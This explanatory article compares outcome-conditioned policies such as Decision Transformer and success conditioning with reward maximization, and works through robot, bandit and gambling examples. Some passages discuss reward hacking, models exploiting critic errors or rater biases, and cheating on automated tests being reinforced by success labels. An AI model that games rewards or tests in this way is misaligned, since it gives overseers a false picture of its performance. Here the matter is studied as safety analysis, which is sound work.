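# Outcome-Conditioned Policies as a Replacement for Reward Maximization in Random and Adversarial Environments

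## How a model acts by assuming an outcome

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program called the agent acts in an environment. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a number called the reward. Training usually aims to find the behavior that earns the most reward on average. Outcome conditioning replaces that aim with a prediction task. A model learns from recorded attempts to predict which action the agent took, given the situation and the result that followed. To act, the agent gives the model the current situation and a good result that has not happened yet, then takes an action the model predicts is likely.

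Researchers took up outcome conditioning because prediction is the most reliable part of machine learning. It could also make agents more cautious, since they would repeat what went well before instead of searching for new ways to raise a score. Whether it can replace reward maximization is fairly easy to settle when every action has one fixed result, but researchers disagree about cases where results depend partly on luck or on someone who wants the agent to fail.

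### States, returns and values

Take a delivery robot at a depot. It can cross a bridge, which takes three minutes, or follow a road, which takes six. Every minute costs 1 point and a delivered parcel earns 10. The robot's position is its state, "bridge" and "road" are its actions at the depot, and one trip is an episode. The return is the total reward of the episode: 10 − 3 = 7 by the bridge, 10 − 6 = 4 by the road. The return-to-go is the part of that total still to come at a given minute. (Many methods also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which the example leaves out.)

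A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the records come from a cautious driver who took the bridge on one trip in four. That habit is the behavior policy, meaning the policy that produced the data. Its value function gives the expected return from each state, which at the depot is ¼ × 7 + ¾ × 4 = 4.75. A second value function also fixes the first action, and gives 7 for the bridge and 4 for the road. The advantage of an action is the second value minus the first: +2.25 for the bridge and −0.75 for the road. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains this with chess. The value function scores a position under a fixed way of playing, and the advantage is how much a particular move gains over the player's habit.

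Reward maximization looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the goal, in essence, as

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The expectation averages over the agent's own random choices and over everything random in the environment. An action that pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise therefore counts for 5, exactly as much as a sure 5. Most algorithms reach for this goal by estimating value functions, by adjusting the policy in the direction that raises expected return, or by both. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, complained that such algorithms are unstable, hungry for data and sensitive to small choices in the implementation.

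### Training and acting

Supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the right answer, has fewer of these problems. But a reward doesn't provide that answer, because it only measures how good the chosen action was, without identifying a better one. *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) quotes an earlier statement by Barto and Dietterich about turning reinforcement learning entirely into supervised learning: "In general, there is no way to do this."

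The way around this obstacle is to treat each attempt, however bad, as a correct example of how to get the return it got. A trip by the road is a poor example of how to deliver quickly, but it is a perfect example of how to score 4. Kumar and colleagues base their procedure on this observation.

1. Collect episodes from any source, whether people, an older program or random actions.
2. Go back through each episode and label every step with the return that followed it. A bridge trip has rewards −1, −1 and +9, so its labels are 7, 8 and 9. A road trip has the labels 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9.
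3. Train a model to predict the action at each step from the state and the label.
4. Choose a target, the outcome the policy is to assume, and put it where the label stood.
5. Draw an action from the prediction and carry it out. Subtract the reward received from the target, and repeat from the new state until the episode ends.

The subtraction keeps the target consistent with the training labels. If the robot starts with a target of 7 and loses a point in the first minute, the target becomes 7 − (−1) = 8, which was the label for the second minute of a bridge trip in training. Step 3 minimizes $-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g_t)$, where $a_t$ is the action, $s_t$ the state and $g_t$ the label. This is the same kind of loss used to train a language model to predict the next word.

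In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) laid each episode out as a repeating sequence of return-to-go, state and action, and trained a GPT-style network on it. The network takes a window of recent steps as input and learns to predict only the actions. Chen, Lu and colleagues found no need to predict states or returns as well. Srivastava and colleagues used a simpler input, made up of the current state, a desired return and the number of steps in which to get it. The number of steps can matter. In their four-state toy world, getting a return of 1 in one step requires a different action from getting it in two.

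The target must also be chosen, and the early papers did this by rule of thumb. Chen and colleagues set it by hand, for instance at the highest possible score. For evaluation, Srivastava and colleagues used the average return of the best episodes so far, and Kumar and colleagues used a value one standard deviation above the center of a distribution that they kept shifting toward the higher returns in the data.

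The method described so far is return conditioning, in which the label is a number. Success conditioning instead labels each episode as a success or a failure and trains only on the successes. Developers of language models routinely sample many answers from a model, keep those that pass a check, and fine-tune the model on them. Russo (2026) counts this as success conditioning in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*.

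### What the trained policy computes

With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it, the result of this training has an exact form. Write $\beta(a \mid s)$ for the behavior policy and $g$ for the outcome. The model learns the probability of the action given the state and the outcome, which by the definition of conditional probability is

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{P(a, g \mid s)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

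The numerator is the chance that the old policy picks $a$, times the chance that $g$ follows once it has. Substituting gives Bayes' rule:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) interpret conditioning on an outcome as reweighting past behavior. An action becomes more likely if the outcome followed it more often than it followed the average action in that state, and less likely if the outcome followed it less often. For continuous returns, *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula with probability densities.

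At the depot, set the target to 7. Every bridge trip returned 7, so $P(7 \mid \text{bridge}) = 1$. No road trip did, so $P(7 \mid \text{road}) = 0$. Over all trips the return was 7 a quarter of the time. The conditioned policy is

$$P(\text{bridge} \mid 7) = \tfrac14 \times \frac{1}{1/4} = 1, \qquad P(\text{road} \mid 7) = \tfrac34 \times \frac{0}{1/4} = 0$$

The robot now always takes the bridge, which is the best policy, even though its teacher usually took the road and its training never compared the two. With a target of 4, it would always take the road. With a target of 8 at the depot, the formula gives zero divided by zero, because no trip from there ever returned 8. A real network still produces an action by extrapolating from nearby targets. This can work well. On some Atari games, such as Seaquest, Chen and colleagues could set targets above the best return in the data and still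 get sensible behavior.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the robot's success holds more generally. The conditioned policy is optimal if rewards and transitions are deterministic, if the target equals the best return achievable from the starting state, which may itself be random, and if that return has a nonzero probability of occurring in the data. The second condition requires someone to know that the robot's target should be 7, whereas a reward maximizer would find the best return without being given a target.

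Because the formula multiplies by $\beta(a \mid s)$, an action that the old policy never took has probability zero whatever the target. The other term, $P(g \mid s, a)$, depends on how the old policy acted after taking the action. If the driver had dawdled after crossing the bridge, the bridge would have looked worse than it is.

When a policy is conditioned on success, the chance of success after an action is that action's value, $Q(s,a)$, and the overall chance of success is the value of the state, $V(s)$. Conditioning therefore multiplies each action's old probability by $Q(s,a)/V(s)$. If an action succeeds 60 percent of the time in a state where the old policy succeeds 40 percent of the time, it becomes one and a half times as likely.

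The return-conditioned formula does not include the expected return, which is the quantity that reward maximization optimizes. This does no harm in a deterministic environment, because an episode that returned 7 shows that its actions reliably lead to 7. In a random environment, the formula can favor a risky action that succeeded by luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) takes its title from this failure.

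### Where the methods came from

Srivastava and colleagues trace the practice of relabeling an attempt with whatever it achieved to Kaelbling's 1993 work on reaching goals. Schmidhuber (2019) extended it to rewards in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, drafts of which date back to December 2017. He proposed using rewards as inputs instead of predicting them, in commands such as "get so much reward within so much time". Every pair of moments in an agent's past yields one such command and the action that began to fulfill it, so Schmidhuber estimates that a single trial of 1,000 steps provides about half a million training examples. Srivastava and colleagues turned the proposal into a working algorithm, upside-down reinforcement learning (UDRL), in which the agent also retrains on its own new attempts. Kumar and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method and acknowledged that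 a significant gap remained between it and the best reinforcement learning methods of the time.

*Decision Transformer* seemed to close much of that gap in 2021. The method learned from fixed datasets, without making new attempts. On nine standard datasets of simulated walking and running, where 100 is expert level, it averaged 74.7, against 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning, then the leading method based on value functions. *RvS* (2021) put goal-conditioned and reward-conditioned policies into a common framework. However, the tests behind these results had little randomness. *You Can't Count on Luck* notes that earlier work relied mainly on deterministic robot simulations and nearly deterministic Atari games.

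The founding papers discussed this difficulty. Schmidhuber began with deterministic environments "for didactic purposes" and suggested that in random ones the agent should train on expected rewards instead of observed ones. Srivastava and colleagues warned that their method of choosing targets does not suit arbitrarily random environments, and left that problem to future work.

An altered form of the idea has since been used in large robots. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model by the company Physical Intelligence that folds laundry and makes espresso. During training, each action comes with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and in use the model is given the positive label. The company trains a separate value function to choose the labels for training, whereas *Decision Transformer* was designed to work without one. On some of the hardest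 tasks, the full training method, which also includes human corrections, more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour.

### Chance and opponents

An unpredictable environment can be random or adversarial. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts the weather, which is uncertain but "does not play against the algorithm", with spammers, who change their messages to get past a filter. The robot's environment is random if high wind closes the bridge on one day in five, whatever the robot does. It is adversarial if a rival courier studies the robot's trips and blocks the bridge on the mornings when the robot is most likely to use it.

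*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) formally distinguishes random from adversarial environments by their losses, the opposite of rewards. In the random case, the losses in every episode come from one fixed distribution, which the learner does not know. In the adversarial case, the environment may choose any losses at the start of each episode based on the learner's algorithm and everything that has happened so far, but not on the learner's upcoming random draws. An opponent may also control which state comes next. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) studies the case where an opponent picks the transition at a few steps of each episode and the other transitions are random.

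Outcome conditioning relies on $P(g \mid s, a)$, a frequency taken from past records, and whether that frequency still holds depends on what produced it. If wind closes the bridge one day in five, it will hold next month too, and the only question is whether conditioning uses it well. But a rival who closes the bridge may change strategy, so the frequency only describes how the rival used to play. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) argues that a high return in Decision Transformer's training data may be due more to a weak opponent than to a good action, and that a policy that learns from it can fail against a stronger opponent.

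### Two meanings of "safe"

The claim that outcome conditioning is safer than reward maximization can mean that the new policy performs no worse than the one that produced the data and does not drift into situations the data don't cover. Russo proves that success conditioning, if the model fits the data exactly, "cannot degrade performance or induce dangerous distribution shift".

Safety can also mean that a system neither exploits flaws in its reward nor causes harmful side effects on the way to its target. The reward is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what people want but can differ from it. The robot's reward, for example, counts only minutes and parcels. If some of the three-minute trips in the records sent pedestrians jumping aside, a policy with a target of 7 will repeat those trips along with the others. Its return will be 7, as requested, and no measurement of performance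 will show anything wrong. Chen and colleagues warn in the conclusion of *Decision Transformer* that a malicious reward designer could produce unintended behavior, because their model acts on desired returns.

A policy can be safe in the first sense but not in the second. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with invented figures for a drone that provides network coverage. Raising the target from 0.72 to 0.90 increases service satisfaction from 82 to 88 percent, but it also increases the safety violation figure from 0.05 to 0.22.

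## The case that conditioning is enough, and safer

Supporters of outcome conditioning argue that an agent with a good but ordinary target will rarely do anything strange. Marks (2022), in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, illustrated this with two ways of getting a computer to draw a cat. The first is to adjust an image until an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, gives it the highest possible score for "cat". This produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur that doesn't look like a cat, because the search has left the range of pictures the classifier learned from, and high scores outside that range mean very little. The second is to train a generative model on captioned pictures, so that it learns to produce new pictures like them. Given the caption "cat", it draws a normal-looking cat.

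Marks compared maximizing a reward to the first method. An agent that optimizes a score hard enough may bring about a very odd situation that happens to score well. A Decision Transformer trained on human play works more like the second method. Given a high target score, it plays like a person who gets high scores.

### Staying near the data

Imitating recorded behavior could prevent harms that the reward leaves out. Suppose the people in the records never knocked over a vase, because they knew that nobody wants broken vases. A model that imitates them is unlikely to break one, even if the reward ignores vases. Marks expected that such a model would also be unlikely to hack its reward (earn a high score in a way the designers didn't intend), deceive people or resist being switched off, as long as the records contain none of these behaviors. And because the model learns from existing records,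 it can't break anything while it is learning. However, it is as unlikely to discover a good new strategy as a harmful one.

Steiner (2022), in *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good*, made a similar case for language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to earn the highest ratings it can from people, even by exploiting their biases. Conditioning on a rating that human answers regularly get should produce answers typical of that rating, with more variety than RLHF gives. Steiner thought some exploitation would remain and grow as the target became more extreme. He also noted that conditioning tends to perform worse, and was less sure of its advantage for agents that act in the real world.

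The choice of target therefore matters. Marks preferred to target a high percentile of the rewards seen so far, which makes the agent a kind of quantilizer, a design that picks at random from the higher-scoring part of ordinary behavior. He was more nervous about weighting outcomes by the exponential of their reward, because a large enough reward could make a very unlikely action likely.

Marks also wanted agents to improve by retraining on their own attempts, which can introduce new behavior. He argued that a harmful discovery would at least spread slowly. Suppose an agent has 10,000 stored episodes, aims for the top 5 percent of rewards, and finds one hack with an enormous reward. Of the 500 episodes in the top 5 percent, 499 are still normal, so a model that predicts those episodes well can't hack every time. A commenter replied that a capable model might learn from a single outlier that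 much higher rewards exist, and switch to the hack at once. Marks answered that the target comes from the stored records, and that the model learns to imitate past episodes that earned that reward, without working out how to obtain it.

Marks's answer fits the training procedure, but the delay may be short. Conditioning on the top 5 percent of episodes makes any behavior that always scores in that range 20 times as common. If each round replaced all the stored episodes with new ones and the model fitted them exactly, the hack would go from 1 episode in 10,000 to 1 in 500, then 1 in 25, then 4 in 5. People watching the agent would have about three rounds to notice it.

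Marks described this part of his post as somewhere between "suggestive argument sketches" and attempts to justify an intuition. He acknowledged that a generative model might behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, and that bad behavior might differ only slightly from good behavior. His argument also does not establish how close the agent stays to its data or whether it improves at its task. Russo answers both questions exactly for success conditioning.

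### The optimization problem behind success conditioning

Conditioning on success multiplies each action's old probability by $Q(s,a)/V(s)$. Russo calls the result the success-conditioned policy, $\pi_+$, and rewrites it in terms of the advantage $A(s,a)$:

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\left(1 + \frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)$$

Suppose the delivery robot succeeds if its parcel arrives on time. Wind closes the bridge on one day in five, so the bridge succeeds 80 percent of the time. Because of traffic, the road succeeds only 40 percent of the time. The old driver took the bridge on a quarter of trips and succeeded on ¼ × 0.8 + ¾ × 0.4 = 50 percent of them. The bridge's success rate is 1.6 times this average, and the road's is 0.8 times. Conditioning on success multiplies each route's probability by these ratios, which raises the bridge from 25 to 40 percent and lowers the road from 75 to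 60 percent. The new success rate is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 56 percent.

Russo's theorem uses two further quantities. The chi-squared divergence measures how far a new policy has moved from the old one in a given state:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)^2$$

It takes each action's relative change in probability, squares it, and averages the squares using the old probabilities as weights. For the robot, this gives ¼ × 0.6² + ¾ × 0.2² = 0.12.

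Action-influence measures how much the choice of action affected success under the old policy. It is the squared coefficient of variation of the success probability across actions, meaning the standard deviation divided by the mean, squared:

$$I(s) = \left(\frac{\mathrm{Stdev}_{a \sim \beta}\,[Q(s,a)]}{V(s)}\right)^2 = \sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)^2$$

The action-influence is zero if every action succeeds equally often, or if the old policy always took the same action. For the robot, the action-influence and the change in policy are both 0.12. This equals the relative gain in its success rate, which rose from 50 to 56 percent.

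Russo proves that this happens in every state:

$$\frac{\sum_a \pi_+(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)}{V(s)} = \chi^2(\pi_+ \,\|\, \beta) = I(s)$$

The left side is the relative gain from choosing one action with the new policy and then continuing with the old one. Russo also shows that $\pi_+$ is the exact solution of an optimization problem, although nobody sets that problem up when training on successes:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s d^+(s)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \beta) \;\le\; \sum_s d^+(s)\,I(s)$$

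Here $d(s)$ is the average number of times the old policy visits state $s$ per episode, and $d^+(s)$ is the same average over successful episodes only. The first sum estimates how much a new policy would improve on the old one. This estimate uses states and advantages measured under the old policy, so it is reliable only for policies that behave similarly, and the constraint keeps the new policy close enough for that.

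Reinforcement learning already has such trust-region methods, including Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and its popular approximation, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Their users choose how far the policy may move in each update. In success conditioning, the data determine this limit, which equals the total action-influence.

The proof follows from the Bayes formula, which rearranges to $\pi_+/\beta - 1 = A/V$.

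1. Put $A/V$ into the definition of chi-squared divergence. The result is the average of $(A/V)^2$ under the old policy, which is the action-influence.
2. Average the advantage under the new policy. This gives $\sum_a \beta A + \sum_a \beta A^2/V$. The first term is zero, because advantages always average to zero under the policy that defines them. Dividing the second by $V$ gives the action-influence again.
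3. To show that no allowed policy does better, rewrite the estimated improvement. With $\rho$ for the old policy's overall success rate, $d^+(s) = d(s)V(s)/\rho$, since states from which success is likely appear more often in successful episodes. For any policy, the estimated improvement is then proportional to an average of $(\pi/\beta - 1)$ times $A/V$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can't exceed the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes. The constraint keeps the first factor no larger than the second. The policy $\pi_+$ reaches the maximum because its two factors are identical.

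### Why chance cannot lower the success rate

None of these steps requires a deterministic environment. Whether an action becomes more or less likely depends on $Q(s,a)$, its success rate averaged over everything random that may follow. If a robot takes the road and happens to meet no traffic, its lucky trip goes into the training set with the other successes. But only a small share of the trips by road succeed, so the road's probability falls. Training discards failed episodes, but they still have an effect because they add nothing to their action's share of the successes.

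The identity covers one action by the new policy followed by the old one. To extend it to whole episodes, start by using $\pi_+$ for the first step only. The gain is an average of squares, so it can't be negative in any state. Now use $\pi_+$ for the second step as well. Whatever state the agent has reached, the switch again does no harm. Repeating this until $\pi_+$ makes every choice gives

$$V_{\pi_+}(s) \ge V(s)\,\big(1 + I(s)\big)$$

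where $V_{\pi_+}(s)$ is the new policy's chance of success from state $s$. The argument also deals with distribution shift, in which a new policy ends up in states that its predecessor rarely visited. The new policy does visit states in different proportions, but it is at least as good as the old one in all of them.

However, the model can't reproduce the luck in its training data. Every episode it learns from was a success, but the robot succeeds only 56 percent of the time because the model can copy the choice of the bridge, not the absence of wind.

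Russo extends the guarantee to returns that vary in size by rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1, then labeling each episode a success with probability equal to its return. The probability of success then equals the expected return, so the theorem applies unchanged. For example, an action that returns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise is labeled a success in 50 percent of its episodes, while an action that always returns 0.6 is labeled a success in 60 percent, so conditioning favors the second action.

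Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, reach a similar result without random labels. They apply the multiplier $Q/V$ directly to problems with nonnegative rewards at every step and prove that the expected return never falls. In that general setting, the new policy does not come from conditioning on an event, so supervised learning on successful episodes alone won't produce it.

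### What happens to rare actions

Marks hoped that behavior absent or rare in the data would stay that way. Under Russo's formula, absent behavior does stay absent, because an action with probability zero keeps probability zero. Whether rare actions stay rare depends on how the trust region measures distance.

Most methods use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a \pi \log(\pi/\beta)$, in which the ratio of new to old probability appears inside a logarithm. Chi-squared divergence squares that ratio, so making a rare action common increases the divergence much more. Suppose the old policy takes an action with a tiny probability $\delta$, and the divergence limit is $\varepsilon$. Raising the action's probability to $p$ adds about $(p-\delta)^2/\delta$ to the chi-squared divergence, so $p$ can't go much above $\sqrt{\varepsilon\delta}$. It adds about $p\log(1/\delta)$ to the KL divergence,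 so $p$ can reach roughly $\varepsilon/\log(1/\delta)$. As $\delta$ shrinks, the highest possible probability therefore falls much faster under chi-squared than under KL. If the old policy took the action once in a million times and the limit is 0.1, chi-squared allows a probability of about 0.03 percent and KL about 1.2 percent.

Chi-squared divergence penalizes a policy much less for dropping actions than TRPO's KL divergence does. If the old policy has action probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, moving all the probability to one of the common actions gives a chi-squared divergence of about 1, while moving it all to the rare one gives 49. TRPO measures KL with the two policies swapped, so the divergence is infinite if the new policy drops any action the old one took. TRPO therefore preserves variety, whereas success conditioning can settle on one action if the old policy took it often.

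Research on language models gives independent reasons to prefer chi-squared limits. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) studies models trained to maximize a learned estimate of human preferences, and proves that a KL penalty is too weak to stop them from exploiting the estimate's errors far from the data. If $R$ is the largest possible reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, KL can let an answer become about $e^{R/\lambda}$ times as likely as before. Adding a chi-squared penalty reduces this factor to about $1 + R/\lambda$. When $R/\lambda$ is 10, the factors are roughly 22,000 and 11. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves that a chi-squared penalty can guarantee improvement in the true reward when the proxy reward correlates with it under the old policy. However, it measures divergence over the states and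 actions visited, while Russo measures it over the actions in each state.

The same contrast explains why Marks is uneasy about exponential weighting. He shows that weighting episodes by the exponential of their reward gives exactly the policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty. Success conditioning weights each action by its success rate, so doubling that rate only doubles the weight.

These comparisons support conditioning, but they hold the limit fixed, whereas success conditioning sets its own limit. Since $Q$ can't exceed 1, no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of $1/V$. If the old policy succeeds half the time from some state, an action it took there once in a million times can become at most twice as likely. But if the old policy almost always fails and the rare action is the only one that works, $V$ is as small as $\delta$, and the new policy takes the rare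 action every time. The method is therefore cautious only where the old policy was already reasonably competent. Marks likewise limited his proposal to tasks for which people can demonstrate a safe way of acting, even an unskilled one.

### The cost is timidity

Russo shows the method's weakness with a two-armed bandit, a problem with a single choice between two options. One arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with 0.505. The old policy picks each half the time and succeeds at a rate of 0.5. After conditioning on success, it picks them with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and its success rate is

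$$0.495^2 + 0.505^2 = 0.50005$$

Always choosing the better arm would give 0.505, so conditioning closes 1 percent of the gap. The relative gain, the chi-squared divergence and the action-influence are all 0.0001. A method that compared the arms could tell them apart after a few tens of thousands of pulls of each, and would then never choose the worse one. Success conditioning barely changes the policy even with unlimited data, because both arms appear in the successful episodes almost equally often.

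The method fails badly here as a way of finding the best policy in one step, but Russo presents it as a conservative improvement. The identity also makes a weak result easy to detect before anyone uses the new policy. One can run the old and new models on successful episodes held out from training, compute the chi-squared divergence between their action probabilities at each step, sum over the steps, and average over episodes. If the fit is exact, the result equals the estimated relative improvement. This requires no new attempts or labels. By contrast, a reward maximizer that has gone wrong may change its behavior drastically, and its designers might discover this only after deployment. How well the measurement works in large training runs, where no fit is exact, remains an open question.

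Success conditioning can be modified to change the policy more. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, prove that the old policy improves under any weighting that is never negative and rises with an action's advantage. Success conditioning is one example, and raising its weights to a higher power gives others. In the bandit, a power of 100 would put 88 percent of the choices on the better arm. Frans and colleagues approximate this while the agent acts by amplifying the difference between the model's outputs with and without the success label. On goal-reaching tasks this sometimes doubled the success rate of ordinary goal conditioning, but it takes the policy further from its data, and too much amplification hurt performance. Another option is to repeat the conditioning step. Brun and Sun prove that exact repetition converges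 to the best policy that uses only actions the original policy took, and they regard its slowness as partly a benefit because it keeps learning stable.

Some robotics researchers restrain a reward maximizer by also training it to imitate successes. *OGPO* (2026) describes robot policies trained with PPO that learned to exploit errors in the critic, the model that estimates the value of actions. Adding an imitation loss on successful episodes helped "ground the policy toward known good actions", while PPO kept searching more aggressively for improvements. This supports the claim that conditioning is safer, but it does not show that conditioning is enough, because the search for better behavior still came from reward maximization.

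### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee applies to a policy that fits the successful episodes exactly, but a real network fits them only approximately. Russo shows that if the environment is deterministic and the network's imitation loss is $\Delta$ above the minimum, its success rate differs from that of the exact policy by at most $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$. An excess loss of 0.02 could therefore lower the success rate by up to 10 percentage points. In the bandit, the guaranteed gain is so small that the bound rules out a net drop in success rate only if the excess loss is below about five billionths. In a random environment, the bound is looser still if the new policy often visits states that seldom appear in the successful episodes.

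The old policy in the theorem is whatever produced the data, which isn't always an earlier version of the model being trained. *Marathoner* (2026) describes an agent for long computer tasks whose developers had another model, Kimi K3, attempt 53,000 tasks using three agent programs. They counted a run as a success only if it passed every automated test, and fine-tuned their own model on the 40,820 successes. With an exact fit, the theorem would guarantee a model no worse than Kimi K3 working in those programs. The guarantee doesn't cover how the trained model compares with the version before fine-tuning. When the data come from several policies, the state must also include the history of the episode, because the history may indicate which policy was acting.

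The theorem also assumes a single fixed definition of success. Suppose an agent trains for many goals at once and labels each attempt afterward with whichever goal it reached. For a given goal, conditioning improves on the average behavior in the pooled data, most of which came from attempts at other goals. The agent may already have done better than that average when it was trying for that goal, in which case retraining could make it worse.

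Finally, the success label must measure what people want. If a program can pass the automated tests by cheating, cheating runs count as successes, and conditioning makes cheating more common wherever cheating passes more often than honest work. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee covers only the rate of passing tests. A return threshold, which counts every episode above a certain score as a success, can also be a flawed label, and Russo shows that setting it too high can lower the expected return.

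## The case that conditioning mistakes luck for skill

An episode's return depends on chance as well as the agent's actions. Critics of outcome conditioning argue that a model trained on returns will therefore repeat choices that happened to come before good luck. Russo's guarantee protects success conditioning from this objection, but it doesn't generally cover methods such as Decision Transformer, which condition on a particular return.

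### How a target selects for luck

Suppose the delivery robot's road trips still return 4, and its bridge trips return 7 in calm weather. On one day in five, wind closes the bridge while the robot is on it. The trip then takes 20 minutes and returns 10 − 20 = −10. Bridge trips average 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−10) = 3.6, so the road is now the better route. The old driver took the bridge on a quarter of trips, without checking the weather.

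With a target of 7, the robot always takes the bridge, because no road trip ever returned 7. This choice matches the records, but all the bridge trips that returned 7 also had calm weather, which the robot can't control. The real chance of calm weather on a bridge trip is 80 percent, so the robot averages only 3.6.

In the full records, the route and the weather are independent, because the driver ignored the weather. But both affect the return, so selecting trips by their return makes the two dependent. Among trips with a return of at least 4, every bridge trip had calm weather, while a fifth of the road trips had wind. Someone who saw only these trips might conclude that taking the bridge prevents wind. Statisticians call a variable with two causes, such as the return, a collider, and they call this kind of false connection collider bias.

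*You Can't Count on Luck* similarly argues that it makes no sense to treat the lucky episodes as an expert's work, because no policy acting in the real environment could produce only those episodes.

### Hidden causes are a different problem

A model can also go wrong because the person in the records had information that the model lacks. Suppose the driver had listened to an accurate wind forecast and taken the bridge only on calm days. Every bridge trip in the records would return 7 because of the driver's good judgment. A robot without the forecast would learn that the bridge always returns 7, and would be wrong one day in five.

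*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) reduces this error to a choice between two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from the expert's choices but isn't shown where the prize is. When it has to choose, it picks each box half the time, which is reasonable. But it then predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert always found the prize in the chosen box. The model's real chance of a prize is one half, since it chose without knowing where the prize was.

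Over many steps, such a model can reinforce its own mistakes. Ortega and colleagues simulated an expert playing a slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent, and the expert chose the best arm 60 percent of the time. An imitator that didn't know which arm was best settled on a wrong one in two of three runs when it treated its own earlier choices as the expert's. The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, so that it learns from their effects but not from the fact that it chose them. With this change, the imitator mostly chose the best arm by the end of all three runs.

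Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to goals and returns. Choosing a target is an action, so conditioning on it gives the model false information about any hidden fact that helped determine the result. They add that a model's own actions cause no delusion if nothing hidden influenced the recorded choices. Return conditioning can still fail in that case. The driver who ignored the weather had no private information, and nothing added to the records would let the robot at the depot determine whether the wind will rise while it is on the bridge.

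### The gambling game

*You Can't Count on Luck* isolates the effect of luck in a game with a single decision and no hidden information. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (2024) uses the same game and gives the payoffs. The first of three options pays 5 or −15 with equal probability, averaging −5. The second pays 1 or −6 with equal probability, averaging −2.5. The third always pays 1. The data come from a player who picks each option a third of the time and averages −2.17.

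Only the first gamble can pay 5, so a policy with a target of 5 always takes it. For a target of 1, the player got exactly 1 in half of all rounds. The second gamble pays 1 half the time and the sure option always does, which gives

$$P(\text{second gamble} \mid 1) = \tfrac13 \times \frac{1/2}{1/2} = \tfrac13, \qquad P(\text{sure option} \mid 1) = \tfrac13 \times \frac{1}{1/2} = \tfrac23$$

The expected return is ⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 = −0.17. The policy asks for 1, could have had it for certain, and loses money on average. The same calculation works for every return in the data:

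| Target | First gamble | Second gamble | Sure option | True expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | −5 |
| 1 | 0% | 33% | 67% | −0.17 |
| −6 | 0% | 100% | 0% | −2.5 |
| −15 | 100% | 0% | 0% | −5 |

Conditioning on the best result produces the same policy as conditioning on the worst, because both results come from the same gamble. No target makes the policy always take the sure option.

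More data does not help, because even a perfect model trained on unlimited data would give the second gamble a probability of one third when the target is 1. The training data include the rounds where that gamble paid −6, but under a different label, so the model never uses them to judge the gamble for that target. After training on 100,000 rounds, Decision Transformer scored −0.02 with its best target. Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the average value of each action, scored 1.

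Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes the same optimism in a related approach called control as inference. It gives every step a yes-or-no label, "optimal", whose probability is proportional to the exponential of the reward. It then asks which actions are likely if every step was optimal. The value of an action becomes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp V(s')\big]$$

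where $s'$ is the next state. Reward maximization would use the plain average $\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. In the exponential average, one very good outcome can outweigh a disaster that is just as likely. Applied to the gambling game, with all three options equally likely beforehand, the formula puts 95 percent of the choices on the first gamble, for an expected return of about −4.7.

Levine explains that conditioning on optimality changes the environment's probabilities as well as the agent's. The agent acts as if it had some control over chance and could "remove unlikely but extremely bad outcomes of risky actions". The solution is to keep the environment's probabilities at their true values and adjust only the policy. This restores the plain average, and the agent then chooses the sure option 97 percent of the time. In a deterministic environment, the two versions are identical.

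### Which goals conditioning can reach reliably

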